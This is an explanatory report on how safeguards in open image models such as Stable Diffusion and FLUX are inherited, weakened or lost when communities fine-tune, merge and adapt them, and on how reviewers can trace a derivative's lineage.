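# How the safety of open image models changes as communities fine-tune, merge and adapt them

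## Open image models, their safeguards and their derivatives

An open image model turns written descriptions into pictures, and its developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own computer, change it, and publish the changed version on a model hub, a website for sharing models. This practice took off in 2022 with Stable Diffusion. Its release made it possible to generate high-quality images on fairly modest hardware, as Wang, Xu and Lin recount in *Monet* (2026), a study of eight hubs, and a large community of developers began publishing their own variants.

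A base model is a model that others start from. A derivative is any model or adapter made by changing or adding to an existing model, and its lineage is the record of the models it descends from and the changes that produced it. A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from producing unwanted images, whether inside or outside the model's weights. The images that most concern developers include child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent.

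A developer chooses safeguards for one set of model files. After strangers have modified those files two or three times, some of the safeguards may still work, some may work less well, and some may never have been distributed with the files.

Developers of open models usually intend people to change them. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced a model whose image generator has 5.6 billion weights and takes up 11.2 GB, small enough for a good home computer. The company released one version for further training, and common training tools supported it from the day it was released.

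### How the model makes an image

Later changes and safeguards act on three parts of a text-to-image model. The text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors. The denoising network starts from random noise and removes it over a series of steps, each guided by the text vectors. The image decoder converts the result into pixels.

The denoising network itself never handles pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, introduced this arrangement to save computing. An image encoder first compresses each training image into a much smaller array, called a latent, and all the denoising happens there. To train the network, developers take the latent of a captioned image, add random noise ε, and have the network predict that noise from the noisy latent zₜ, the step number t and the text vectors c. Training adjusts the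 weights to make the average squared error small:

L = E ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

Here ε̂ is the network's prediction and E is the average over images, noise and steps. Some newer open models, including FLUX.1, use a closely related method called flow matching.

The text enters through cross-attention layers. Each layer computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where the queries Q come from the unfinished image, the keys K and values V come from the text vectors, and d is the length of a key. For each region of the image, the layer scores every word of the prompt and takes in more from the words with the highest scores. Learned weight matrices produce Q, K and V, so changing those matrices changes how a word affects the image. Several methods of concept erasure, which edits a trained model's weights so that it stops producing a chosen subject, target these layers.

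Developers can and do swap a model's parts separately. *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) describes the main substitutions, in which transformers replace the U-Net, the older design for the denoising network, and larger language models replace CLIP, the text encoder in Stable Diffusion, which reads only 77 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Separable parts also make it less obvious what a download contains. According to *Model formats*, a guide from Hugging Face, which runs one of the largest hubs, a developer can store each part in its own subfolder or pack them all into a single file. Some single files leave parts out. In *How to use single-file diffuser checkpoints*, a post on a user forum, someone gets an error when loading FLUX.1 from one file because the text encoder's weights are missing. People also call such incomplete files checkpoints, although a checkpoint is by definition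 a file holding a model's full set of weights.

### Fine-tuning, adapters and merges

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new images. It usually minimises the same loss L as before and produces a new checkpoint in which any weight may have changed. L has no term that preserves the base model developer's suppression of particular subjects, so the suppression survives only if the new training happens to leave it intact.

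A LoRA adapter (the letters stand for low-rank adaptation) is a much smaller file. Its maker freezes the base model's weights and trains only an addition to them. For a layer with weight matrix W, the adapted layer is

W' = W + sBA

where B and A are two thin matrices and s is a number that sets the strength of the change. If W has m rows and n columns, B is m by r and A is r by n, and the rank r is far smaller than either m or n. The maker usually starts B at zero, so that training begins from the unaltered base model, and sets s to a constant divided by r, as *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains.

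The adapter saves space by storing B and A instead of their product. *FairLoRA* (2024) gives the count as r × (m + n) numbers instead of m × n. For a 1024 by 1024 layer, which has 1,048,576 weights, a rank 8 adapter stores 8 × (1024 + 1024) = 16,384 numbers, one sixty-fourth as many. The product BA is still a full 1024 by 1024 matrix, so the adapter can shift every weight in the layer. The low rank limits the shift to at most eight independent directions but does not limit its size, so an adapter with a small file can still have a large effect.

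*LoRAShield* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of a typical adapter as about 100 MB, compared with more than 5 GB for many full models. Users can adjust an adapter's strength, s, when they generate an image, and they can load several adapters on one base model at once. Adapter makers by convention change only the attention layers of diffusion models, as *OptIMerge* (Shah, Pokle and colleagues, 2026) notes. Some erasure methods also change those layers.

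A merge is a model made by combining the weights of two or more models. The plainest recipe takes a weighted average of each pair of corresponding weights:

θ_new = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two parents' full sets of weights, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the first parent's share. If a weight is 0.30 in one parent and 0.10 in the other, an even merge makes it 0.20. Merging requires no training or training images, only two models with the same architecture, normally descendants of one base model. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) reports that enthusiasts' merges were for a time more popular than both the original Stable Diffusion models and the fine-tuned versions. Most people still use plain averaging for image models, according to *Model Merging* (2026), although it can damage quality when the parents have learned very different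 things.

Makers can also fold an adapter into a checkpoint by computing W' once and saving it in place of W. The adapter is then no longer a separate file that a reviewer could find or detach.

### Where a safeguard can sit

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts safeguards by stage of a model's life, from curating training data to monitoring after release. For someone with a copy of the model file, sorting safeguards by where they are located is more useful, because location determines whether the copy includes them.

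| Place | Typical safeguard | Does copying the weights copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data filtering: removing unwanted images before training | The effect on the model, yes. The filter and the record of what it removed, no. |
| Weights | Concept erasure, or extra training that suppresses a subject | Yes, as the weights stand at the time of copying. |
| Separate checker | Safety checker: a classifier that blocks unwanted images after the model generates them | No. |
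| Hosted service | Filters on prompts and images, bans, reports to authorities | No. |
| Licence | Terms that forbid some uses or require filters | No. The terms may still bind the person who copies. |

Data filtering is the safeguard that persists best when a model is copied, because every copy has the same gaps in its training. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same text-to-image model on collections that differed only in size and in their share of unsafe images, from none to 9.6%, and ran four safety classifiers over 10,000 generated images per model. Filtering lowered the rate of unsafe output without measurably reducing quality. But even after the researchers removed every training image that any of four judges flagged, 13.6% of the output was still unsafe. Replacing the text encoder with one trained for safety reduced that to 9.6%. Part of a model's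 protection can therefore lie in its text encoder, and that part is lost if a copy omits the encoder or a user substitutes a different one. Filtering also doesn't prevent someone from later training the model on the kind of images the developer removed.

Safeguards trained into a model's weights are also copied with the model, but every later change to the model alters those same weights. *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes how Black Forest Labs used several rounds of targeted fine-tuning on its FLUX.2 models to suppress sexual images of real people and of children. Outside testers found 77 to 98% fewer vulnerabilities than in earlier checkpoints. They tested the models as released, and the company acknowledges that the evaluation could not directly measure how fine-tuning or LoRA adapters would affect the safeguards. It expects that circumventing them will take more expertise, data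 and computing than with other models. This is a reasonable guess, since the company knows the models best, but it is still a guess, and many people will use modified versions.

A safety checker is a separate model with its own weights, and it works only if someone runs it. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) describes such checkers as efficient to deploy but says they miss cases unlike those in their training data. Stable Diffusion came with a safety checker, but people who run the model on their own computers can turn it off. Chen and colleagues therefore assume in their threat model that an offline attacker has done so.

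Black Forest Labs applies some safeguards only on its own servers, so they do not cover downloaded copies of its models. There it filters sexual content, hate, gore and depictions of self-harm, attaches metadata that identifies images as AI-made, and reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The company also cannot fix a flaw everywhere once it has published the weights, because it cannot withdraw every copy.

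Licences are meant to close the gap by placing duties on whoever holds a copy of the model. Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* extends its restrictions to derivatives. The FLUX.1 [dev] licence, as reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, requires anyone who distributes a derivative to give recipients a copy of the licence and display a notice beside the files, so in practice this safeguard depends on each successive distributor doing so.

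### One chain of derivatives

In a hypothetical case, a company releases a base model called Alder 1.1. It filtered nudity out of the training data, used concept erasure to suppress what remained, put a safety checker in its own subfolder, and attached a licence that requires a filter on outputs. An earlier version, Alder 1.0, did not have the concept erasure, and model hubs still host copies.

An illustrator fine-tunes Alder 1.1 on her own watercolours and uploads the result as a single file containing the text encoder, the denoising network and the decoder. The file doesn't include the checker or the licence, which remain in the company's repository. Her description names Alder as the starting point but gives no version number, so a reader cannot tell whether the model ever had the erasure, and she may not know about the erasure herself.

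A hobbyist then merges her model, in equal shares, with a model for architectural drawings that someone else had fine-tuned from Alder 1.0. The merge runs without an error because both parents have the same layers in the same shapes. One parent descends from a model with the erasure and the other from a model without it, so the merged model might suppress the subject fully, partly or hardly at all. The merged file looks like any other Alder checkpoint. Unless the hobbyist or his software writes the parents' names and shares into it, only his description on the hub records them. He lists both parents there, but a month later the architectural model's creator deletes its page, and the link to that parent stops working.

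Finally, a games studio trains a LoRA adapter of its mascot on the merge. The upload form asks for a compatible base model, and the studio picks "Alder" from a menu of model families, so the record no longer shows which model the adapter was actually trained on. Training software may save the technical details that other software needs to load the adapter correctly, as Hugging Face's does with the LoRA configuration, but those details need not include an erasure or a missing checker.

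The badger adapter also shows why a reviewer cannot assess an adapter separately from the model and safeguards it is used with. The file contains only the matrices B and A for the layers it changes. A user who loads it on Alder 1.1 with the checker running has much more protection than one who loads the same file on the merge with no checker.

More information can be lost if another hub mirrors the adapter, either by hosting a copy or by linking to one. Wang and colleagues found one hub that labels models as mirrored without naming the site they came from.

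### Left behind, weakened or removed

A safeguard can be "lost" along such a chain in three ways. The first is omission, as when the illustrator uploaded her watercolour model without the safety checker. Her fine-tuning did not affect the checker, and a company that adopts the model can put one back. Comparing the upload's file list with that of the original release is often enough to spot the omission.

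The erasure in her model is a harder case, because her training may have weakened it by accident. Benign fine-tuning is fine-tuning on harmless images with no intent to weaken safeguards, and Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, treat the person who does it as an "unintentional attacker". Under their definition the new images contain nothing harmful and have nothing to do with the suppressed subject, and the training is of the ordinary kind. Their example is a model with nudity erased that someone later fine-tunes on classical sculpture or beach photographs. They measure the damage as a difference,

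Δh = h(after) − h(before)

where h is a harmfulness score for the images that the model makes from one fixed set of harmful prompts. A positive Δh means that the safeguard has weakened. When an erased concept comes back through later training that did not aim to restore it, the result is concept resurgence. The fine-tuned model can go on producing attractive, accurate pictures for ordinary prompts, so its maker has little cause to suspect anything, and a file list is no help. Someone has to generate images from the model before and after the change and compare them.

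Other makers remove safeguards on purpose, by training or editing a model so that it produces what its developer tried to block. These removals are difficult to count. Wang and colleagues, counting versions and copies separately, identified 23,947 models whose own descriptions advertise uses that major hubs prohibit or restrict. Of these, 22,806 were LoRA adapters. Deliberate tailoring for such uses is therefore common, but the figure does not measure how often safeguards are removed. More than a third of the models involve intellectual property infringement, and a maker who starts from a weakly protected base model has little to remove.

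A model's weights don't reliably show why someone fine-tuned it. A model fine-tuned on photographs of sculpture could score about the same on a test as one trained to restore a concept that had been erased. To tell them apart, a hub moderator would need evidence from outside the file, such as the maker's description, the training images or a trustworthy record of the models each was derived from.

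## Recording which safeguards the base model has

A reviewer needs to know which safeguards the base model had to work out which ones a derivative has lost. This information is spread across several sources. The model card, a page the developer publishes alongside the weights, usually describes the training data and intended use. A technical paper may explain how the developer filtered the data. The file list and code show whether the model came with a safety checker, and the developer's policy pages cover the safeguards it applies on its own servers.

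For each safeguard, the reviewer should record the exact release, what the safeguard blocks, which document describes it, and whether a derivative inherits it. Data filtering and changes to the weights are "inherited, as of this release", since later training may have undone them. A checker is "inherited only if included", and filters on a hosted service are "not inherited". If the documents never mention a safeguard, the reviewer should enter "not stated" rather than "none", because a developer may have filtered its data and published nothing about it.

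Across the Stable Diffusion releases of 2022, for example, the developers shipped a separate checker, replaced it with a strict filter on the training data, and then loosened the filter, all within about four months.

### The safety checker in version 1

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* announced the model in August 2022 with two safeguards, a licence that had to accompany every copy and a safety classifier that the software package included by default. Users could "readily" adjust the classifier's parameters.

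The weights themselves had little protection. The developers trained the earliest version on parts of LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web images (*Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, Hugging Face). *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes that data as weakly curated and says it included a substantial amount of sexual material.

As Boykis (2022) explains, the checker converts the finished picture into a vector e with CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space, and compares it with 17 fixed vectors c₁ to c₁₇, each representing a sensitive concept. It blocks the picture if, for any concept i,

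(e · cᵢ) / (‖e‖ ‖cᵢ‖) > τᵢ

The left side is the cosine similarity, which reaches 1 when the two vectors point the same way, and τᵢ is the threshold for that concept. According to a copy of the version 1.5 card on Hugging Face, the developers set the thresholds by hand and hid the concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. A reviewer therefore can't copy a list of blocked subjects from the card and has to enter something vaguer, such as "sexual content, concepts undisclosed".

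The safety checker also blocked harmless pictures. It rejected a picture of dolphins when Boykis used it, and *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) avoided using it to classify images because of its high false positive rate. People with innocent aims therefore had a reason to switch it off, so a missing checker is weak evidence of bad intent.

The file lists show where the checker was and when it disappeared. In *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, from CompVis, the research group that developed the early versions, the checker has its own folder beside the text encoder, the denoising network and the decoder. Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-2-1-base*, a later official repository, has no such folder. Microsoft, which offers a version 2 model for filling in parts of pictures, warns customers that the model does not check its output and recommends adding a separate filter. In *Stable Diffusion v2*,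 a fast.ai forum thread, someone running a Twitter image bot noticed that the checker seemed to be off by default and found no instructions for restoring it. A derivative of version 2 may therefore lack a checker only because its base did.

This affects how to interpret a count from Wang and colleagues' study of eight model hubs. Of the 1,141 full checkpoints they identified as tailored for harmful services, only 45 (about 4%) included the safety checker, and eight of those came with instructions for disabling it.

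Given this count, a company has good reason to expect no checker in a download of this type. The count doesn't show how many makers removed one, because the 1,141 include descendants of bases that never had it. Of the 22,135 models in the study with a disclosed base, including adapters, 4,812 came from Stable Diffusion 1 or 2. The count also leaves out ordinary derivatives. A fairer retention rate would cover only descendants of version 1 and include the harmless ones.

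### The filter in version 2.0 and its loosening in 2.1

Version 2.0 came out in November 2022, and this time the main safeguard was in the training data. According to the *Stable Diffusion v2-base Model Card* on Hugging Face, the developers trained the model from scratch for 1.4 million steps on a part of LAION-5B that they had filtered to remove explicit pornography. They used a classifier from LAION, the group behind the dataset, that estimates the probability that an image is unsafe. They set the threshold at 0.1, so they excluded even images with modest scores. Training from scratch meant that the new denoising network took no weights from version 1.

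Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, gave child protection as the reason. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote, as quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. "NSFW" stands for "not safe for work" and here mostly means sexual. His worry is that a model trained on some pictures of children and others of adult nudity may be able to combine the two without having seen an abusive image, as Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. Developers therefore have to remove the pictures of children, the adult nudity, or both, as well as any illegal images.

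The filter also removed many harmless pictures. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) reported better images of buildings, interiors and landscapes but said that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The company released version 2.1 within weeks of 2.0. It said the new filter was less aggressive and still removed adult content, but made fewer false detections.

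The published thresholds make the change look larger than that description does. According to Microsoft's catalogue page for the model, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, training started from version 2 and ran for another 55,000 steps at the old threshold of 0.1, then for 155,000 steps at 0.98. At 0.98, an image that the classifier considers 90% likely to be unsafe stays in the data. Stability AI may be right that many of the readmitted images were harmless, since a classifier's probabilities can be badly off. But a reviewer who entered "filtered for adult content" for both versions would miss most of the difference between them.

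Version 2.1 is itself a derivative of 2.0. Its developer fine-tuned 2.0 on a less filtered dataset and kept the name and most of the model card. Some copies document this change well. The *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* on Hugging Face, which accompanies a conversion for Apple computers, still lists the parent model, the 220,000 extra training steps and the filter threshold of 0.98.

Entries for the whole line might look like this:

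| Release | Filter on sexual images in the training data | Safety checker |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 series, August to October 2022 | None; weakly curated parts of LAION-5B | Separate folder; inherited only if included |
| Version 2.0, November 2022 | Threshold 0.1; inherited, as of this release | Off by default, according to a user |
| Version 2.1, December 2022 | Mostly 0.98 in the added training, on top of 2.0; inherited, as of this release | No folder in the 2.1-base repository |

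### Why people stayed with version 1.5

A common account of what followed is that users rejected version 2 because it would not make sexual images, and some users did say this. Kamachee and colleagues quote a forum post describing 2.0 as "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content", and The Decoder reported accusations of censorship and one online community's plan to fund its own unrestricted model. These statements from vocal users don't show how many others felt the same way.

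Users also complained about how version 2 handled celebrities and artists' styles. Fortune (2022) described the difficulty of generating celebrities as one of Stability AI's responses to criticism of earlier versions. Mostaque instead attributed it to the text encoder. Version 2 had replaced OpenAI's encoder with one trained on LAION's data, and he said that OpenAI's data had contained many celebrities and artists while LAION's did not. He denied that the company had deliberately removed artists' work. If he was right, part of what users took for censorship was a side effect of changing the encoder.

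Another plausible explanation has nothing to do with content. The new encoder produced vectors of a different size, so people who had collected adapters for version 1 could not use them with the new version. This explanation is an inference from how the files work.

Kamachee and colleagues counted models on Civitai, a large hub, by Stable Diffusion generation. SDXL is the larger model that Stability AI released in July 2023. The last column below gives the estimated number of other models in each generation, which is the first count divided by the ratio.

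| Generation | Models tagged NSFW | Ratio of NSFW to other models | Other models, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 76,000 |
| Version 2 | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 28,000 |

The drop from 37,075 to 186 is about 200-fold, but the number of other models also fell about 80-fold. Most of the drop happened because few people built anything on version 2. The ratio between the two counts, which fell from 0.49 to 0.20, is the better guide to what the data filter did, though even that may partly reflect who chose to stay. Kamachee and colleagues allow that changes in architecture or community preferences may have contributed.

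The filter may also have caused some of the model's general unpopularity by making its pictures of people worse. If so, it reduced misuse partly by making the model less useful to everyone while the old one remained available, and few companies would want to repeat that.

Kamachee and colleagues infer from the backlash and later usage that Stability AI went back to training on sexual images with SDXL. The inference is reasonable, but SDXL's technical report gave no details on the subject, and the usage figures cover what people made after the release, not what was in the training set. The entry for SDXL should therefore be "not stated".

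### The LAION-5B finding and the withdrawal of version 1.5

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported finding child sexual abuse material in the LAION-5B dataset. Creţu and colleagues write that LAION had already tried to keep such images out by comparing files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images and by searching for keywords. LAION released a cleaned version in August 2024, but Kamachee and colleagues point out that developers had by then used the original to train Stable Diffusion and other systems still in common use.

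Also in August 2024, the company Runway took down its Stable Diffusion 1.5 repository, the main one for the model. The shared month is not evidence that the Stanford finding prompted the removal.

Neither event altered a model that already existed. Training uses the images to set the weights, and the finished model no longer uses them, so deleting an image from LAION's collection affects only models trained on the new version. Deleting a repository removes one source of the file, but every downloaded copy still works. Fine-tuned checkpoints and merges work without Runway's repository, and a LoRA adapter works with any copy of its base model.

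Copies were easy to find. One is *Stable Diffusion v1.5* on Hugging Face, which its uploader describes as an archival re-upload made because Runway had taken down the original page. DeepInfra, which runs models for customers, hosts a copy of the version 1.4 card that still includes the instruction to use the safety checker.

Since the withdrawal, a derivative whose page links to Runway's repository as its base has a dead link in place of the model card. A reviewer must rely on a copy that someone else posted and could have edited, so it is worth saving a dated copy of the card and file list whenever one reviews a model.

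The Stanford finding belongs in the training data entry for version 1 and every model derived from it. Version 2 needs a note too, since its developers also used LAION-5B. They filtered the data with a threshold on a pornography classifier, which may well have removed some of the illegal images but can't be assumed to have removed them all.

### What data filtering can and cannot prevent

Creţu and colleagues tested whether removing children from the training data would stop a model from producing child sexual abuse material. They could not lawfully or ethically generate such images, so they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in. They filtered out pictures of children, left in pictures of glasses, and tested whether the model could still combine the two.

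They measured protection by how much effort success would take. If one attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. They call the smallest n that raises this chance to 95% Q. A defence is good enough when

t₁ + t₂Q ≥ t_max

where t₁ is the time needed to alter the model, t₂ is the time needed to make and check one image, and t_max is a period too long for an attacker to accept, such as 20 years. With a closed model, users generally cannot alter the weights, so the developer needs Q to be enormous. With an open model the developer also needs t₁ to be very large, so that altering the model costs about as much as training a new one.

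The filter missed some children. The researchers compared more than 20 automatic detectors that read the image, the caption or both. The best found 93.9% of the pictures of children in one test set but wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children. In a collection of billions of images, missing 6% of the pictures of children would leave millions of them in the data. Checking LAION's English-language collection one image at a time with the best methods would also take between 10 and 476 years, although developers can shorten this by running many machines at once.

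The team then trained models from scratch, with and without filtering, on two public collections of 2.3 million and 34.3 million images, and human raters judged the results. With the filtered models, Q was 12 for the smaller collection and 9 for the larger. A Q of 12 means that between 22 and 24% of single attempts succeeded. When an algorithm refined the prompts, Q fell to 9 and 7. Filtering lowered success rates and made the people in the successful pictures look seven to eight years older than those from unfiltered models, but a user can still make a dozen attempts in minutes.

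Fine-tuning removed most of the limited protection that filtering provided. After brief further training on pictures of children, the filtered model needed one more attempt than the unfiltered model on the smaller collection, and no more on the larger. Filtering also made no significant difference when the researchers trained a model to depict a particular child.

To test whether a perfect filter would do better, the researchers chose a subject the model could not have seen, a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. No prompt they tried produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of it, 87 of 100 images showed it wearing glasses. The character's name contains the Spanish word for kitten, which might have helped, so they repeated the test with the letters shuffled and got 85. The complete gap in the training data therefore stopped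 people who only wrote prompts, but not people who trained the model further.

Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering gives "no protection to open-weight models". Their results support this for anyone willing to fine-tune, with some limits. Glasses are simpler to add than sexual content, the test pictures all had faces, and every model used the version 1 design. The researchers expect larger collections to make an attacker's task easier, because more pictures of children would slip past the filter. As is usual, they trained only the denoising network on the filtered data and used a ready-made text encoder. The maker of a ready-made encoder may have trained it on unfiltered images, and Mostaque said that the training data for Stable Diffusion 1's encoder was unknown. A reviewer should therefore note which parts of a model a data filter covered.

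Filtering also affected harmless subjects. On the larger collection, the filtered model was worse at producing playgrounds, presumably because most playground pictures had children in them. It also produced older women when asked for a "mother". A detector with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems and caused others.

Kamachee and colleagues cite the same experiments but are more optimistic about filtering. They agree that enough fine-tuning can teach a filtered model to make sexual images, but argue that many people won't bother. A substantial share of those who make non-consensual intimate imagery are teenagers with little technical skill, and an extra step may put them off. They compare this to research on piracy, which found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, even though determined users could still find the pirated copies.

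The two positions are compatible because one is about what a capable attacker can do and the other is about what most people will do. Sharing makes the latter harder to rely on, because only one person has to do the fine-tuning. Once that person uploads the result, everyone else can download it without special skill. Filtering the base model then helps only as long as few such derivatives exist or hubs take them down.

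### What developers state about current models

A developer's statement that it filtered the training data does not show that the filter worked. Kamachee and colleagues reviewed what the developers of ten popular families of open video models had published about preventing sexual misuse. Alibaba's report on its Wan models has one sentence on filtering, with no threshold or test. Yet on the forums the researchers searched, Wan accounted for 40% of the results about these ten families in sexual communities, compared with 16% in general ones.

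That comparison depends on the measure. When the researchers counted videos on Civitai, Wan accounted for nearly the same share of the sexual ones (94%) as of the rest (91%). Search results are also a rough measure of use, and sexual content in general is a rough measure of abuse of real people.

The other nine developers had mostly published even less about their safeguards. None of the ten reported trying to suppress sexual content after training, releasing the model in stages, or testing how it behaved after fine-tuning. Five had licences that prohibit non-consensual intimate imagery. The researchers wrote to all ten developers. One replied that it had filtered its data and run some tests, but gave no specifics.

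The argument about filtering applies directly to image models, since its main evidence is the history of Stable Diffusion. The finding that a few base models account for most sexual derivatives also seems to hold for images. In Wang and colleagues' data, three families account for 79% of the harmful models with a disclosed base. The counts of what developers reported don't apply to image models, because they cover ten video families as of late 2025 and some developers of image models have published a good deal more.

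For Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2, for example, a reviewer can enter the safety fine-tuning as "inherited, as of this release" and cite the outside tests, noting that they did not cover derivatives. The reviewer can enter the filters on the company's own servers as "not inherited".

Stability AI's *Stable Safety*, a page of current commitments, provides less detail. The company says that it applies "robust filters" to the training data of Stable Diffusion versions "developed exclusively by Stability AI", which may not cover version 1 because outside groups helped to develop it. The page gives no threshold or test result, so a reviewer can record these filters only as "inherited, strength not stated". The company's filters on prompts and images run only in its hosted services, so the entry for them is "not inherited".

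Commitments like these cover a company's models in general, but safeguards can differ between releases, as they did between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1. The outside tests of FLUX.2 are therefore not evidence about FLUX 3 Image Klein, which belongs to a newer generation of Black Forest Labs models. Similarly, Alibaba makes both Wan and the open image model Qwen-Image, but the Qwen-Image entry cannot rely on one sentence about filtering in a report on video models. Each Qwen-Image release needs an entry based on its own model card and paper.

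## Establishing where a derivative came from

A reviewer can use a record of the base model's safeguards to assess a derivative only if they know which release the derivative came from. The quickest way to find out is to check the uploader's declaration. If that is missing or doubtful, the reviewer can compare the derivative's weights with those of likely parent models, and can sometimes look for a watermark in the images it generates.

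### Declared parents

On Hugging Face, an uploader can name a model's parent in an optional metadata field, which the hub displays as a tag. The tag can also identify the type of change as fine-tuning, an adapter, a merge or quantization (storing the weights less precisely to make the file smaller). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected the metadata of 1.86 million models and linked each tagged model to its parent to form family trees. One tree starts from a language model by IBM and contains 147 models over five generations. IBM's model has 18 children, but only two have children of their own.

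FLUX.1 [dev], an image model from Black Forest Labs, has more recorded direct derivatives than any other model on the hub. All of them start from the company's choices about safeguards.

Model cards tend to get shorter from one generation to the next. When parent and child both have one, the parent's is on average about twice as long, a difference of about 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives have cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated", which probably comes from the training software. A short automatic card can still be good evidence of lineage, because the software can fill in the name of the model it loaded. It is less likely to repeat what the parent's developer wrote about filters or checkers, although Laufer and colleagues measured the cards' length, not which details were lost. The declared licence also often changes between parent and child.

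A reviewer also shouldn't assume that a model is the parent because its page looks similar. Laufer and colleagues compared the metadata of related models and found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. The closest match to an undocumented model is therefore more likely to be a sibling than the parent.

### How much of the record is missing

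Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face have a declared parent. They propose a "Model Atlas", a map of all public models and the changes that connect them, and drew a first version from about 63,000 documented models.

The two studies disagree about how many models have a card. Laufer and colleagues report that 67% do, while Horwitz and colleagues write in one place that over 50% don't and in another that over 60% don't. The studies used different snapshots of the hub and may have treated nearly empty cards differently. The 67% figure is better supported because Laufer and colleagues downloaded the cards and give an exact count of 1,247,149. But a card doesn't necessarily name a parent, so the figure of fewer than 30% matters more here.

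Of 33,870 models that others name as a source, 1,612 had disappeared from the hub, leaving broken links. Runway's repository for Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the most, with 3,038. Horwitz and colleagues restored it to their map by hand.

The Atlas also shows that about half of the derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.4 are adapters. That share grew with each later generation up to FLUX, where nearly all derivatives are adapters. More than 96% of computer vision models, a group that includes image classifiers as well as generators, are recorded as one step from a base model, compared with 55% of language models. Recorded merges are about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models.

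There is reason to doubt that those records are complete. If they were, tracing an image model would usually be easy, because its parent would be a well-known base with its own documentation. But in the Alder example, the record puts the badger adapter one step from its base when it is really three steps away. When an uploader names a famous ancestor instead of the actual parent, the chain looks shorter than it is.

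The figure for merges is even less certain. It is hard to reconcile with Akiba and colleagues' report that enthusiasts' merges are popular. This may be partly because image merges are on other hubs and partly because their makers do not declare them. Horwitz and colleagues report that many merged models come from a few popular software libraries that write the parents' names into the model card. An image merge made with other software and uploaded with one parent's name looks like an ordinary fine-tuned model in these data.

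Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, relied less on the tags. They paid annotators to search cards, papers and code for the origins of 2,875 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, which account for about half of all downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. They estimate that 7% of downloads go to models at least two derivations deep ("2+ series of derivations"). This is a rough figure that covers all types of model together, and the paper's shares for individual kinds of second-round change add up to more than 7%. It doesn't contradict the Atlas, which counts models rather than downloads, because a few deep but popular models could account for the 7%.

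All three studies cover only Hugging Face, which is their biggest limitation for image models. Kamachee and colleagues' counts imply that Civitai alone hosts over 110,000 models from the first generation of Stable Diffusion, more than the entire first Atlas. Disclosure habits may differ there too, since more than 90% of the harmful models that Wang and colleagues found across eight hubs disclose a base. Hugging Face itself had grown to nearly three million models by July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which describes a tool for tracing language models.

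Hubs could require uploaders to declare more about a model's origin. Horwitz and colleagues consider this "doomed to fail" and compare it with code documentation, which everyone recommends but few people write. That seems too pessimistic about a single required field, but they are right that a new rule would do nothing for the millions of models already online, whose origins a reviewer has to establish from the weights.

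### Measuring kinship

Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually moves them only slightly. Two models that developers trained separately have unrelated weights, even if they have the same architecture. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, therefore measure how closely two models are related by the average distance between their corresponding layers:

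D(u, v) = (1/L) Σ ‖uₗ − vₗ‖

Here uₗ and vₗ are the weights of layer l in the two models, and L is the number of layers. The researchers tested this on a family of 21 models they had trained over three generations. The distance between two models' weights rose with the number of steps between them on the family tree (correlation 0.99).

An adapter leaves a more specific trace, even after someone folds it into a checkpoint. A reviewer who has the right base can subtract its weights W from the checkpoint's weights W', which leaves the adapter's addition, sBA, whose rank is at most the adapter's rank r. If the difference in every layer has a rank of 8 or less, the checkpoint is almost certainly that base with a rank 8 adapter folded in. Two checkpoints made from the same base with adapters of rank 8 and rank 16 differ by a matrix of rank 24 at most. Saving and rounding the weights adds a little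 noise, so the researchers ignore components of the difference below a small threshold. On models with adapters of varying rank, this test recovered every family tree, while the plain distance D got 78% of the links right.

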